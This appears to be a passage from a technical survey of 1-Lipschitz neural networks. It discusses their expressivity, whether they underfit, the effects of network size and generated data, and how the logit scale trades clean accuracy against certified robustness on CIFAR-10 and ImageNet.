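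Béthune and colleagues define their class of networks by the row limits but train networks with orthogonal matrices. Neither type contains the other. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees is orthogonal, but the absolute values in each of its rows sum to 1.41. They acknowledge that the orthogonal networks lacked a universality theorem, but say they had not come across a function these networks failed to approximate.

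Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, found one. Their N-function has a single input and three straight pieces:

- x + 1 for x ≤ −1/2
- −x for x between −1/2 and 1/2
- x − 1 for x ≥ 1/2

They proved that a network with spectral-norm limits on every layer cannot express the function exactly if its activation has only two linear pieces, as ReLU and the absolute value do. The same holds for MaxMin. They also trained MaxMin networks with three layers of width 40 on 1,000 points between −3 and 3, and concluded that these networks seem unable even to approximate the function well.

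The N-function is the signed distance function for a boundary at −1, 0 and 1. By the rescaling argument, a MaxMin network can still fit all the labels on this line, but it can't have the largest possible certificate at every point.

To remedy this, Prach and Lampert propose an activation shaped like the N-function, with two learned corner points. It lets a network of width 2 express every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable made of finitely many straight pieces. For image classification, though, they describe it only as a competitive replacement for MaxMin, which suggests that this limit is not the main one for image classifiers.

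Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, showed that skip connections can overcome ReLU's limitations in 1-Lipschitz networks. Their layer computes x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), which is 1-Lipschitz for step sizes τ from 0 to 2/‖W‖². With W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and τ = 2, it maps a pair of numbers to their maximum and minimum, so this kind of ReLU layer can reproduce MaxMin exactly.

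Maxima and minima are enough because every continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minima of linear functions. For instance, the N-function is max(min(x + 1, −x), x − 1). To compute it this way, the first layer has to produce all three linear pieces from the single input x. Its weights are 1, −1 and 1, which gives it a spectral norm of √3. Limiting that norm to 1 therefore rules out this construction, even though the N-function is 1-Lipschitz.

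Murari and colleagues avoid the problem in two ways:

- Their first theorem leaves the first layer unconstrained and requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz. As they point out, earlier residual designs do limit that layer to norm 1, and the theorem does not cover those.
- Their second theorem uses explicit limits on every layer and a fixed width of d + 3 for d inputs, or 3,075 for CIFAR-10. The network carries a copy of the input along and computes the linear pieces one at a time. Some of its layers are not 1-Lipschitz on their own, although the network is.

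Two more results show that what a network can fit depends on where the constraint applies. *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) proves that networks with a single hidden layer are universal if the constraint applies only to the network as a whole. That condition is hard to enforce in training. For networks with spectral-norm limits on every layer, *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks* (2023) proves universality if the final output may be multiplied by up to √2. In a two-class problem, that factor would reduce the certificate by at most about 29%.

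### Networks with several outputs

These Euclidean results all concern networks with a single output, but an image classifier has one logit per class. Brau and colleagues write in their 2026 tutorial that, as far as they know, universality has not been proven for several outputs. Murari and colleagues show that a version of their networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but the approximating networks are not guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz. They leave enforcing this constraint to future work.

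This gap matters little for fitting labels. Each logit of a 1-Lipschitz classifier is a 1-Lipschitz function with one output, so a separate network can approximate each one. The difference between two such logits changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the certified radius is the margin divided by 2 instead of by √2. This makes the certificate 29% smaller but doesn't reduce accuracy if the approximation is close enough. Nobody has proved that a single network with a joint Lipschitz bound of 1 can match this accuracy without shrinking the certificate.

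### Fitting labels with a margin

Béthune and colleagues trained the random-label network with two different losses. One was cross-entropy at a logit scale of 256. The other, HKR, rewards large margins directly, and they set its target margin to 36/255. The certified accuracies below are for the training images.

| Loss | Training accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
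| Cross-entropy, s = 256 | 99.9% | 38.2% | 2.1% |
| HKR | 99.8% | 91% | 19% |

Both networks fit nearly all the labels, but the certified radii of their training images differ greatly. At a scale of 256, a margin of 0.04 already brings the cross-entropy loss on an image down to about 0.0035, even when all 99 wrong classes are tied. That margin certifies a radius of only about 0.03.

Fitting labels with a margin also takes more capacity than fitting the labels alone. Prach and Lampert cite proofs that fitting noisy training data robustly requires many times more parameters than data points. They also cite a proof that for some data a simple robust classifier exists, but any classifier based on 1-Lipschitz scores has to fit a much more complicated function. A network may therefore be large enough to memorize its labels but too small to give each of them a useful margin. If the loss still penalizes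 small margins, training may leave some labels unfitted.

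## Measured underfitting and the effect of larger networks

A 1-Lipschitz network can fit its training images poorly for at least four reasons. The logit scale may be so low that correcting a mistake barely reduces the loss. The loss may require margins that are hard to achieve. The network may have too few parameters to compute a function that fits the images. Or the optimizer may not find such a function in the available training time.

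Published results rarely separate these causes. Most papers report only test accuracy, which can be low because the network underfits or because it generalizes poorly. The most informative experiments measure accuracy on the training images, or change one of the four factors and keep the others fixed.

### Logit scale

Béthune and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, using cross-entropy at several logit scales. They trained an unconstrained network on the same subsets for comparison. They published the training and validation accuracies only as curves.

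At low scales, training and validation accuracy are close together, and both level off at a value that more training images do not raise. At higher scales the gap is wider, and closing it takes more images. The unconstrained network overfits severely. Béthune and colleagues describe its validation accuracy as the limit that a 1-Lipschitz network would reach as the scale grows.

Béthune and colleagues varied only the scale and the number of training images, and the same network fit better at a higher scale. The plateau is therefore not due to a lack of capacity, though it could be mistaken for one because the network can't fit its training images and more data doesn't help.

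A low scale hurts accuracy as well as the loss because images that are already classified correctly still produce large gradients. With the two-class loss at s = 1, a correctly classified image with a signed score of 0.5 produces a gradient 61% as large as that of a misclassified image with a score of −0.5. At s = 10, the figure is below 1%. Training at a low scale therefore keeps enlarging margins that are already positive, even when this leaves harder images misclassified.

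### The margin that training demands

With a suitable loss, a very small 1-Lipschitz network can classify well. Béthune and colleagues report 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a convolutional network with about 0.4 million parameters and no skip connections, batch normalization or dropout. *LipNeXt* reports 85.0% clean test accuracy for a network with 256 million parameters, trained for certified accuracy without extra data. The training recipes differ in many ways, but the choice of loss matters more here than the 600-fold difference in size.

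Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, designed a 1-Lipschitz architecture and trained it with different losses. One loss gave 93.2% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and another gave 61.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. The first result shows that the architecture's layers don't prevent high accuracy.

The cost grows with the radius. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, list results for their CIFAR-10 network at four radii, each with the clean accuracy of the model they used:

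| Certified radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 87.0% | 69.5% |
| 0.5 | 74.3% | 52.2% |
| 0.75 | 70.0% | 41.7% |
| 1.0 | 68.1% | 35.1% |

*LipNeXt* has a similar pair of results on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its one-billion-parameter network reached 55.9% clean accuracy when the researchers trained it for a radius of 36/255, and 40.2% when they trained it for a radius of 1. Doubling the parameters to two billion raised these figures by only 1.1 and 0.8 points. (The two models also differed in other training settings.)

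Prach and Lampert offer one reason why requiring a margin lowers accuracy. They split the CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The last 1,024 of the 3,072 components account for only 0.02% of the variance, but an ordinary network given only these components reached about 39% test accuracy, against 10% for guessing. Prach and Lampert conclude that a robust classifier can't use these components, even on the training images.

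A rough calculation agrees with them. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, two random CIFAR-10 images are about 20 apart. Keeping 0.02% of the variance multiplies distances by √0.0002 ≈ 0.014, so the typical distance becomes about 0.28. The certified radii of two images with different labels can sum to at most the distance between them. Two images at the typical distance could therefore just reach 36/255 each, while two closer images could not both reach it.

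An ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy on images with the first 512 components removed, which keep only about 2% of their variance. Much of what an ordinary network can use therefore lies in small variations, which can only give a 1-Lipschitz network small margins.

### The claim that Lipschitz networks lack capacity

Hu and colleagues write that the best Lipschitz-based methods tend to underfit rather than overfit. They started with LiResNet, a residual convolutional network that several of them had published earlier. Enlarging it beyond about a dozen blocks and 512 channels brought diminishing returns. They write that the network at that size still lacked the capacity to overfit CIFAR-10's training set.

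Hu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the bounds of LiResNet's blocks multiply, so a small excess in each one compounds and a deep network is restricted more tightly than necessary. They therefore added capacity near the end of the network, in dense layers, which connect every input value to every output value.

They didn't fix every layer's bound at 1. For the convolutions they used a method called GloRo, which computes each layer's Lipschitz constant during training and includes the resulting certificate in the loss. They measured the changes one after another, as certified accuracy at 36/255:

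| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 12 blocks, 512 channels | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| Plus 8 dense layers | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| Plus orthogonal weights in the layers after the convolutions | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| With orthogonal residual layers in place of the 8 dense layers | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| Plus a better supply of generated images | 78.1% | 50.1% |

The dense layers brought the largest gain of any change to the architecture. Doubling their number to 16 added only another 0.3 to 0.4 points. Blocks that mix information between distant parts of the image also add parameters, but they changed the results by at most 0.3 points in either direction. The position and type of the extra parameters evidently mattered more than their number.

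These are all test results. Hu and colleagues don't publish the training accuracies that would show underfitting directly, so they infer it from how test accuracy changes with extra layers and extra data.

### Generated images

Every network in that table had extra training images from a diffusion model, a program that learns to produce new pictures resembling a given collection. Hu and colleagues then varied the mixture of real and generated images for their final network:

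| Real : generated images per batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 : 2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1 : 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| 0 : 1 | 75.4% | 47.6% |

When trained without generated images, the enlarged network certified fewer test images than the original LiResNet trained with them (69.2% against 70.0% on CIFAR-10, and 39.0% against 41.5% on CIFAR-100). The measured benefit of extra capacity therefore applies to training with generated images.

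The benefit of adding generated images is hard to reconcile with underfitting, because more data usually helps networks that overfit. Hu and colleagues argue that generated images are easier to classify on average, noting that training accuracy rises faster on them. A network trained only on real images uses much of its capacity on hard cases, such as outliers and images close to the boundary. Adding easy images frees capacity for learning a robust boundary.

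That could be right, but a larger dataset would also raise test accuracy if the main problem were generalization. Comparing certified accuracy on the real training images after training with and without generated data would help distinguish the two explanations. If Hu and colleagues are right, adding easier images should raise this accuracy. If generalization is the problem, it could stay the same or fall while test accuracy rises.

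The generated images also carry some outside information, because Hu and colleagues used a classifier pretrained on 940 million images to discard the 20% that least resembled their intended class. At equal proportions of real and generated images, this filtering added 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-100.

### Fitting CIFAR-10 with a large margin

Prach and Lampert tested whether 1-Lipschitz networks have enough capacity to fit CIFAR-10 with certified margins. They trained an eight-layer fully connected network with AOL layers and a convolutional network with Convex Potential Layers. Both were trained for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, using cross-entropy loss with a logit scale of 4 and an offset of √2, which corresponds to a certified radius of 1.

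Both networks fitted the training set robustly. The fully connected network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual threshold. Both networks did much worse on the test images at every radius. The training results and Béthune and colleagues' random-label result show that neither the 1-Lipschitz constraint nor a demand for large margins prevents a network from fitting 50,000 fixed images.

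Data augmentation probably partly explains why LiResNet reportedly could not overfit CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images reduced to their first 16 principal components. Without augmentation, the networks reached 97% certified accuracy on the training set. With random crops, flips and erased patches, they reached 64%. Augmentation changes each image slightly every time the network trains on it, so the network has to fit a much larger set of images with the same number of parameters.

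Training time also matters. Prach and Lampert remark that robust overfitting seems to need many epochs, and 3,000 epochs at their batch size of 256 come to almost 600,000 weight updates.

Prach and Lampert conclude only that the networks had enough capacity to fit the existing training set, not that they could robustly fit the whole distribution of natural images. They expect larger networks to help once the training data grows by a few orders of magnitude.

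### Why a margin can take extra neurons

Even so, margins use up capacity. Klas Leino's *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) shows how, using an example of points in a plane that a simple piecewise-linear boundary can separate.

A network with two hidden neurons can represent that boundary. But to certify the points, its output must also grow at the right rate on both sides, so each level curve, along which the output is constant, must stay the same distance from the boundary. Around the outside of a corner, a curve at constant distance is an arc, and a function made of flat pieces needs many pieces to follow an arc closely.

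With ten times as many hidden neurons, the level curves improved but still couldn't follow the data tightly. With a hundred times as many, the network certified nearly all the points. Leino suggests that too little capacity may show up in practice as underfitting, and not necessarily as many robust points that lack a certificate. That makes sense for training methods that include the certificate in the loss. If the network can't give two nearby groups of points both a margin, training can lower the loss by moving the boundary at the expense of one group.

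### The universal law of robustness

Hu and colleagues also cite a theoretical reason to expect too little capacity. Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) shows that fitting n noisy data points in d dimensions with a smooth function requires on the order of n · d parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each, so n · d is about 1.5 × 10⁸. Without the smoothness requirement, about n parameters can be enough to fit the labels.

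The idea behind the proof is as follows.

1. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, as points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere do. Under this assumption the function has almost the same value on almost all inputs, with typical deviations of about L/√d.
2. To fit noisy labels, the function's small deviations have to match the random part of the labels on many of the n points. The probability of this is roughly exp(−nd/L²).
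3. A network with p parameters can compute roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

Rearranging gives L ≥ √(nd/p), up to constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes noisy labels, a training error below the noise level, and weights of limited size. CIFAR-10 satisfies these conditions only loosely, and its low label noise weakens the bound. Its images also vary mostly along a few directions (the first 16 principal components account for about 72% of the variance), so d = 3,072 probably overstates the relevant dimension.

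The theorem uses labels of size about 1 and inputs of length about 1. CIFAR-10 images, after subtracting the mean, have a length of roughly 14 if pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. An L of 1 in the theorem's units therefore corresponds to a certified radius of about 14 in pixel values, a hundred times the usual threshold.

For a radius r in pixel values, the required L is about 14/r, and the parameter count is nd · r²/14². This is roughly 16,000 parameters at r = 36/255 and roughly 800,000 at r = 1. These figures ignore constants, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but they are far below the tens of millions of parameters in current Lipschitz networks. The law therefore gives little reason to expect underfitting at the radii people measure.

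The law also doesn't show that nd parameters are enough. It means that smaller networks can't fit noise smoothly, but a larger network may still have an unsuitable architecture, or training may not find a smooth solution. The law is about fitting the training data, so it doesn't imply that a network with nd parameters will generalize.

### From 64 million to two billion parameters

*LipNeXt* tests larger sizes than earlier work could afford. Most of the earlier 1-Lipschitz networks in its comparison recompute an orthogonal matrix from free parameters at every step, which is expensive. The new method updates the orthogonal matrices directly and corrects small errors once per epoch. It also replaces convolutions with operations that shift some of the channels by one position. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

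| Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, quadrupling the network raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2 points, but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Even larger networks had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy. The researchers call this robust overfitting and attribute it to the small dataset. Adding generated images prevented it in networks of up to 512 million parameters, although the gains at the larger radii were small.

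On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy stops rising with network size unless the data grows too. The paper gives no training accuracies, so we can't tell whether the larger networks fit their training images better. Still, a lack of capacity doesn't easily explain the pattern, since extra capacity made the certified results worse. This is hard to reconcile with the diagnosis that Hu and colleagues made in 2023, when the networks were smaller.

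The gains continued on ImageNet, which has many more images. On a subset of 400 classes, the researchers widened a 32-layer network four times, roughly doubling its parameter count each time, from about 64 million to one billion. Certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 24.5%, 26.2%, 28.2% and 30.0%, with no sign of slowing. Clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%.

Extra depth helped less. At a fixed width of 2,048 channels, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but accuracy was only 26.9% with 64 layers and 26.8% with 128. With the parameter count fixed at one billion, 32 layers did best.

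On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, going from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 21.1% to 22.4% at radius 1, and from 40.3% to 41.2% at radius 36/255. The networks still benefit from more capacity, but at about one point per doubling, it would take many doublings to close a gap of this size.

### Optimization

A network may have enough parameters and still fit poorly because training doesn't find the right weights. Hu and colleagues in effect tested this by changing only the constraint on the dense layers of their final network, keeping its backbone, data and settings fixed. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 was 75.4% with AOL layers, 77.0% with ordinary dense layers under the GloRo penalty, and 78.1% with their own orthogonal layers.

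An AOL layer can represent any square orthogonal matrix, so a network with AOL layers can compute every function that the network with orthogonal layers can. Its lower result must therefore be due to the function that training selects. The learning curves also show that the ordinary dense layers started well behind two competing layer types and overtook them only after about 300 to 600 epochs. Hu and colleagues explain that these layers need more steps to become nearly orthogonal.

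Prach and Lampert found that increasing only the amount of computation improved certified test accuracy, but with diminishing returns and much less than increasing the amount of data did. They also note that in the 2024 comparison of 1-Lipschitz layers, methods with very different computational requirements reached similar robust accuracy. They take this as a sign that the main obstacle is more basic than the choice of layer.

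### Transformers under an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tested how much a tight bound limits a very different kind of model, the transformer, which is the network behind current language models. They trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in internet text. They limited the size of every weight matrix throughout training and removed the normalization layers that usually keep training stable. They measured distances by the root-mean-square size of each token's vector, so their bounds aren't directly comparable with Euclidean ones.

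| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Validation accuracy | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 |
| 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 3.81 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 |
| 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 3.58 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 |
| No bound | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 |

The network with a Lipschitz bound of 10 was little more than half as accurate as the baseline. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to use four times as much text and loosen the bound to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

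The network's real sensitivity is probably far smaller than the proven bound, which multiplies worst cases over all layers. The measured activations stayed well below those worst cases. On one large batch of text, the largest activation in the 10²⁶⁴ network was 160, against 148,480 in the baseline. The table therefore relates accuracy to the proven bound, and the relationship between accuracy and the true Lipschitz constant may be very different.

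The results from Newhouse and colleagues don't show what caused the lost accuracy, because the bound of 10 already includes a final logit scale of 8, and the same weight limits that lower the bound also restrict what each layer can compute. They report only validation results, and they chose the weight limits and logit scales by trial because they found no principled way to set them.

On a smaller task, a tight Lipschitz bound did little or no harm to performance. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that was larger and trained for longer. The baseline may not have been carefully tuned. Loosening the transformer's bound to about 6 lowered its loss to 1.20.

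The clearest evidence about optimization comes from a comparison of AdamW, the common choice, with Muon over 2,400 small networks. Muon's updates have a small spectral norm that is known in advance, so it is easier to combine with limits on the weights. Muon consistently reached a lower validation loss at a lower Lipschitz bound, both for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and for transformers on Shakespeare. In one matched pair of CIFAR-10 networks, both about 45% accurate, the network trained with Muon and a cap on the weights had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. The optimizer doesn't change which functions a network can compute, so some of the accuracy that networks lose under a tight bound comes from how they are trained.

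## Logit scale as a control between accuracy and robustness

A 1-Lipschitz network trained at a higher logit scale fits its training images better, but beyond some scale its certified radii shrink. Both effects come from how strongly each image influences the weights during training.

### How the scale weights the training images

In the two-class loss log(1 + exp(−s·m)), m is the signed score y·f(x), which is positive when the network classifies the image correctly. When m rises slightly, the loss falls at the rate

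s / (1 + exp(s·m))

The s in the numerator is the same for every image, so it acts like a larger learning rate, and an optimizer such as Adam cancels most of it. The remaining factor, 1 / (1 + exp(s·m)), is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class. It differs between images and measures how strongly each one influences the weight update.

| Signed score of the image | s = 0.1 | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 |
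|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (misclassified) | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.007 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.000000002 | almost 0 |

At s = 0.1, an easy image with a score of 2 contributes nearly as much to the gradient as a misclassified one. This matters because a 1-Lipschitz network can't raise all scores at once. Suppose that shifting the class boundary would raise the scores of ten easy images from 2 to 2.1 and lower the score of one hard image from 0.1 to −0.2. At s = 0.1, the shift reduces the total loss on the easy images by about three times as much as it increases the loss on the hard image, so training moves the boundary and misclassifies the hard image. At s = 10, the easy images contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the boundary stays put.

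At very large scales, the images with the smallest scores dominate the gradient. At s = 100, a correctly classified image with a score of 0.1 contributes a gradient about 22,000 times as large as one with a score of 0.2. If the network can classify every training image correctly, the function with the lowest loss at such scales is the one whose smallest margin is as large as possible.

With several classes and a small scale s, the loss is approximately log K − s·(F_y − F̄), where K is the number of classes and F̄ is the average of all the logits. Training then maximizes the true class's lead over the average logit, but the prediction and the certified radius depend on its lead over the largest other logit. For example, if the true class has a logit of 0.5, another class has 0.6 and the other eight have zero, the true class leads the average by 0.39, but the network misclassifies the image.

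### The Wasserstein limit

Béthune and colleagues work out what training optimizes as the scale approaches zero. The Taylor expansion of the two-class loss is

log(1 + exp(−s·y·f)) = log 2 − s·y·f/2 + s²·f²/8 − …

The constant log 2 doesn't affect training, and for small s the squared term is negligible next to the linear one, so minimizing the loss means maximizing the average of y·f(x). In a two-class 1-Lipschitz network, |f(x)| is the certified radius, so this average counts the radius as positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one. Béthune and colleagues call it the mean certifiable robustness.

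If both classes are equally frequent, the largest possible average is half the Wasserstein-1 distance between them. This distance is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the points of one class to turn its distribution into that of the other. By a result called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, it equals the largest difference that any 1-Lipschitz function can achieve between its average values on the two classes. As s → 0,

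min over f of (4/s) · (average loss − log 2) → −W₁(P, Q)

where P and Q are the distributions of the two classes. One factor of 2 comes from the expansion and the other from averaging over two classes.

The formula requires equally frequent classes. If one class is more common, adding a larger constant to f in its favour always raises the average score, so the average has no maximum. For any positive s, the squared term in the loss limits this constant, but the limit grows as s shrinks.

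A function that maximizes the average score can be a poor classifier. In their Proposition 3, Béthune and colleagues prove that for every ε between 0 and ½ there are two non-overlapping classes on a line for which every such function has an error above ½ − ε. Their construction looks like this with 20 points per class:

1. Place the positive points at 0, 4, 8, …, 76 and the negative points at 3, 7, 11, …, 79.
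2. The cheapest way to move the positive class onto the negative one shifts each positive point 3 units to the right. An optimal f has to use its full slope along each of these moves, so it falls by exactly 3 from each positive point to its partner.
3. The next positive point is 1 unit further on, so f can rise by at most 1 before it gets there. The values at the positive points therefore fall by at least 2 each time.
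4. A function classifies both points of a pair correctly only if its value at the positive point lies between 0 and 3. Since these values are at least 2 apart, this can happen for at most two pairs. In each of the other 18 pairs, one point is wrong.

The best possible accuracy is therefore 22 out of 40, or 55%. Béthune and colleagues give 52.5% because they count only one fully correct pair, but two are possible, for example with the values 2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −2.5 at the points 0, 3, 4 and 7. This miscount doesn't affect the proposition, since accuracy still approaches 50% as the number of pairs grows.

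The signed distance function classifies all 40 points correctly, with an average score of 0.55. The functions that maximize the average reach 1.5 because they have a long slope that gives some points very large positive scores and others very large negative ones.

Béthune and colleagues show that, at scales above zero, the gradient of the cross-entropy equals the gradient of a transport problem between reweighted versions of the two classes, provided that a bias balances their errors. Each image's weight is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. The weights are nearly equal at a small scale, but at a large scale almost all the weight falls on images that the network misclassifies or nearly misclassifies. In an unconstrained network, the Lipschitz constant grows during training, which has the same effect as gradually raising the scale.

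### A minority point and a majority point

A two-point example shows at which scale a network starts to classify a minority correctly. Put a positive point with weight 0.1 at position 0 and a negative point with weight 0.9 at position 1. The loss falls when f(0) rises and when f(1) falls, so the best 1-Lipschitz function uses its full slope between them. This gives f(0) = a and f(1) = a − 1, and only a remains to be chosen. At the optimum, the two points pull equally hard:

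0.1 / (1 + e^(sa)) = 0.9 / (1 + e^(s(1−a)))

which is the same as 1 + e^(s(1−a)) = 9(1 + e^(sa)). Solving for a gives:

| Logit scale s | Score of the positive point | Score of the negative point | Accuracy | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −21.1 | 22.1 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | −1.34 | 2.34 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | −0.29 | 1.29 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 100% | 0% |
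| 100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |

At s = 1, the function misclassifies the positive point. It classifies the negative point correctly by a margin of 2.34, but that point has nine times the weight, so its loss gradient still balances that of the positive point. The function classifies the positive point correctly only when a > 0, which requires 1 + e^s > 18, or s > ln 17 ≈ 2.83. At s = 0.1, it gives both points a probability of about 0.1 of being positive, which is close to the frequency of the positive class.

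The certified accuracy at radius 1 drops from 90% to 0% at some scale between 2 and 4. When both points are classified correctly, their radii sum to at most 1, so certifying the majority at radius 1 requires misclassifying the minority.

If the majority has r times the weight of the minority and the points are a distance d apart, the minority is classified correctly when s·d > ln(2r − 1). Halving the distance doubles the required scale, whereas increasing r from 9 to 99 raises it only from 2.83/d to 5.28/d. Minority examples very close to the other class therefore need the largest scales.

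Béthune and colleagues trained a network on a similar problem in which each class consisted of a large cluster with weight 0.9 and a small one with weight 0.1. At high scales, the network fitted both clusters in each class. At low scales, it ignored the small ones as if they were noise. Whether this is a mistake depends on the data. If the small clusters consist of mislabelled images, ignoring them improves accuracy on new images.

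### Early evidence on CIFAR-10

The small CIFAR-10 network with 88.2% validation accuracy, mentioned earlier, belongs to a series that Béthune and colleagues trained with basic data augmentation. They varied the logit scale of the cross-entropy and the parameters of two margin-based losses. For each loss, the results formed a curve from accurate networks with little robustness to robust networks with lower accuracy. They could move along the curve by changing a loss parameter, without changing the architecture.

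Their experiment on dataset size used a different setup, but it shows more precisely how the best scale depends on the radius. The table gives results for networks trained on all the training images. "Attacked" is the accuracy under PGD, an attack that follows the network's gradient to find a harmful perturbation.

| Logit scale | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Attacked at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
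|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 39.5% | 33.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 43.4% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 48.2% | 36.2% | 29.3% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 53.5% | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 2.0% |

The best scale for certified accuracy is 2 at a radius of 36/255, 1 at 72/255 and 0.5 at 108/255. At each radius, every scale below the best one gives both lower accuracy and lower certified accuracy, so the two trade off only above the best scale.

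The gap between certified and attacked accuracy also grows with the scale. At a radius of 36/255, it is 2.5 points at a scale of 0.25 and almost 22 points at a scale of 8. The attack may have missed some harmful perturbations, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. But the size of the gap suggests that much of the drop in certified accuracy at high scales occurs because the certificate becomes loose. The certificate is calculated as if the network had its maximum permitted slope around each image, and at a high scale training does little to push the slope toward that maximum.

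Because the two experiments scaled their inputs differently, a scale of 8 here corresponds to about 0.03 on the trade-off curves.

### From L = 1 to L = 128

Chiron and colleagues ran the most detailed recent sweep, in July 2026. They raised the network's Lipschitz bound L, which has the same effect during training as changing a scale in the loss. Their network has 18 layers, and they multiplied each layer's bound by L^(1/18), which is only 1.31 even for L = 128.

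They trained each network for about 2,200 epochs on CIFAR-10. The middle columns of the table below give accuracy at a certified radius of 36/255 and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at a radius of 0.5. The next column is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. The last column is calculated rather than measured. It gives the pull on the true logit of an image that has just reached a radius of 36/255, as a share of the largest possible pull. The calculation assumes pixel values from 0 to 1 and equal logits for the nine wrong classes.

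| L | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | AutoAttack at 0.5 | Confidence − accuracy | Remaining pull at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% | −23.0 | 88% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% | −13.5 | 80% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% | −3.2 | 27% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% | +1.5 | 1.5% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% | +5.5 | almost 0 |

The network with L = 1 is worse than the one with L = 4 on all three measures of accuracy, including a 15-point drop in clean accuracy, so choosing L = 1 does not trade accuracy for robustness. It certifies a larger share of the images it classifies correctly, 89% against 79%, but it classifies far fewer images correctly. Anyone who compares a standard network with a 1-Lipschitz network at the default scale of 1 will therefore overestimate how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust.

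Above L = 4, clean accuracy trades off against certified accuracy. Raising L from 4 to 16 increases clean accuracy by 7 points and lowers certified accuracy by 15. Raising it from 32 to 128 increases clean accuracy by 2 points and lowers certified accuracy by 30.

The last column may explain why certified accuracy falls. At L = 4, the pull from an image that has just reached the radius is still 80% of full strength, so training continues to enlarge its margin. At L = 32, almost no pull remains, and at L = 128 the pull is below 1% at a radius of only 0.04. The networks with large L could have larger radii, since they can represent every 1-Lipschitz function after rescaling. But once an image is classified correctly with a small margin, enlarging that margin reduces the loss very little.

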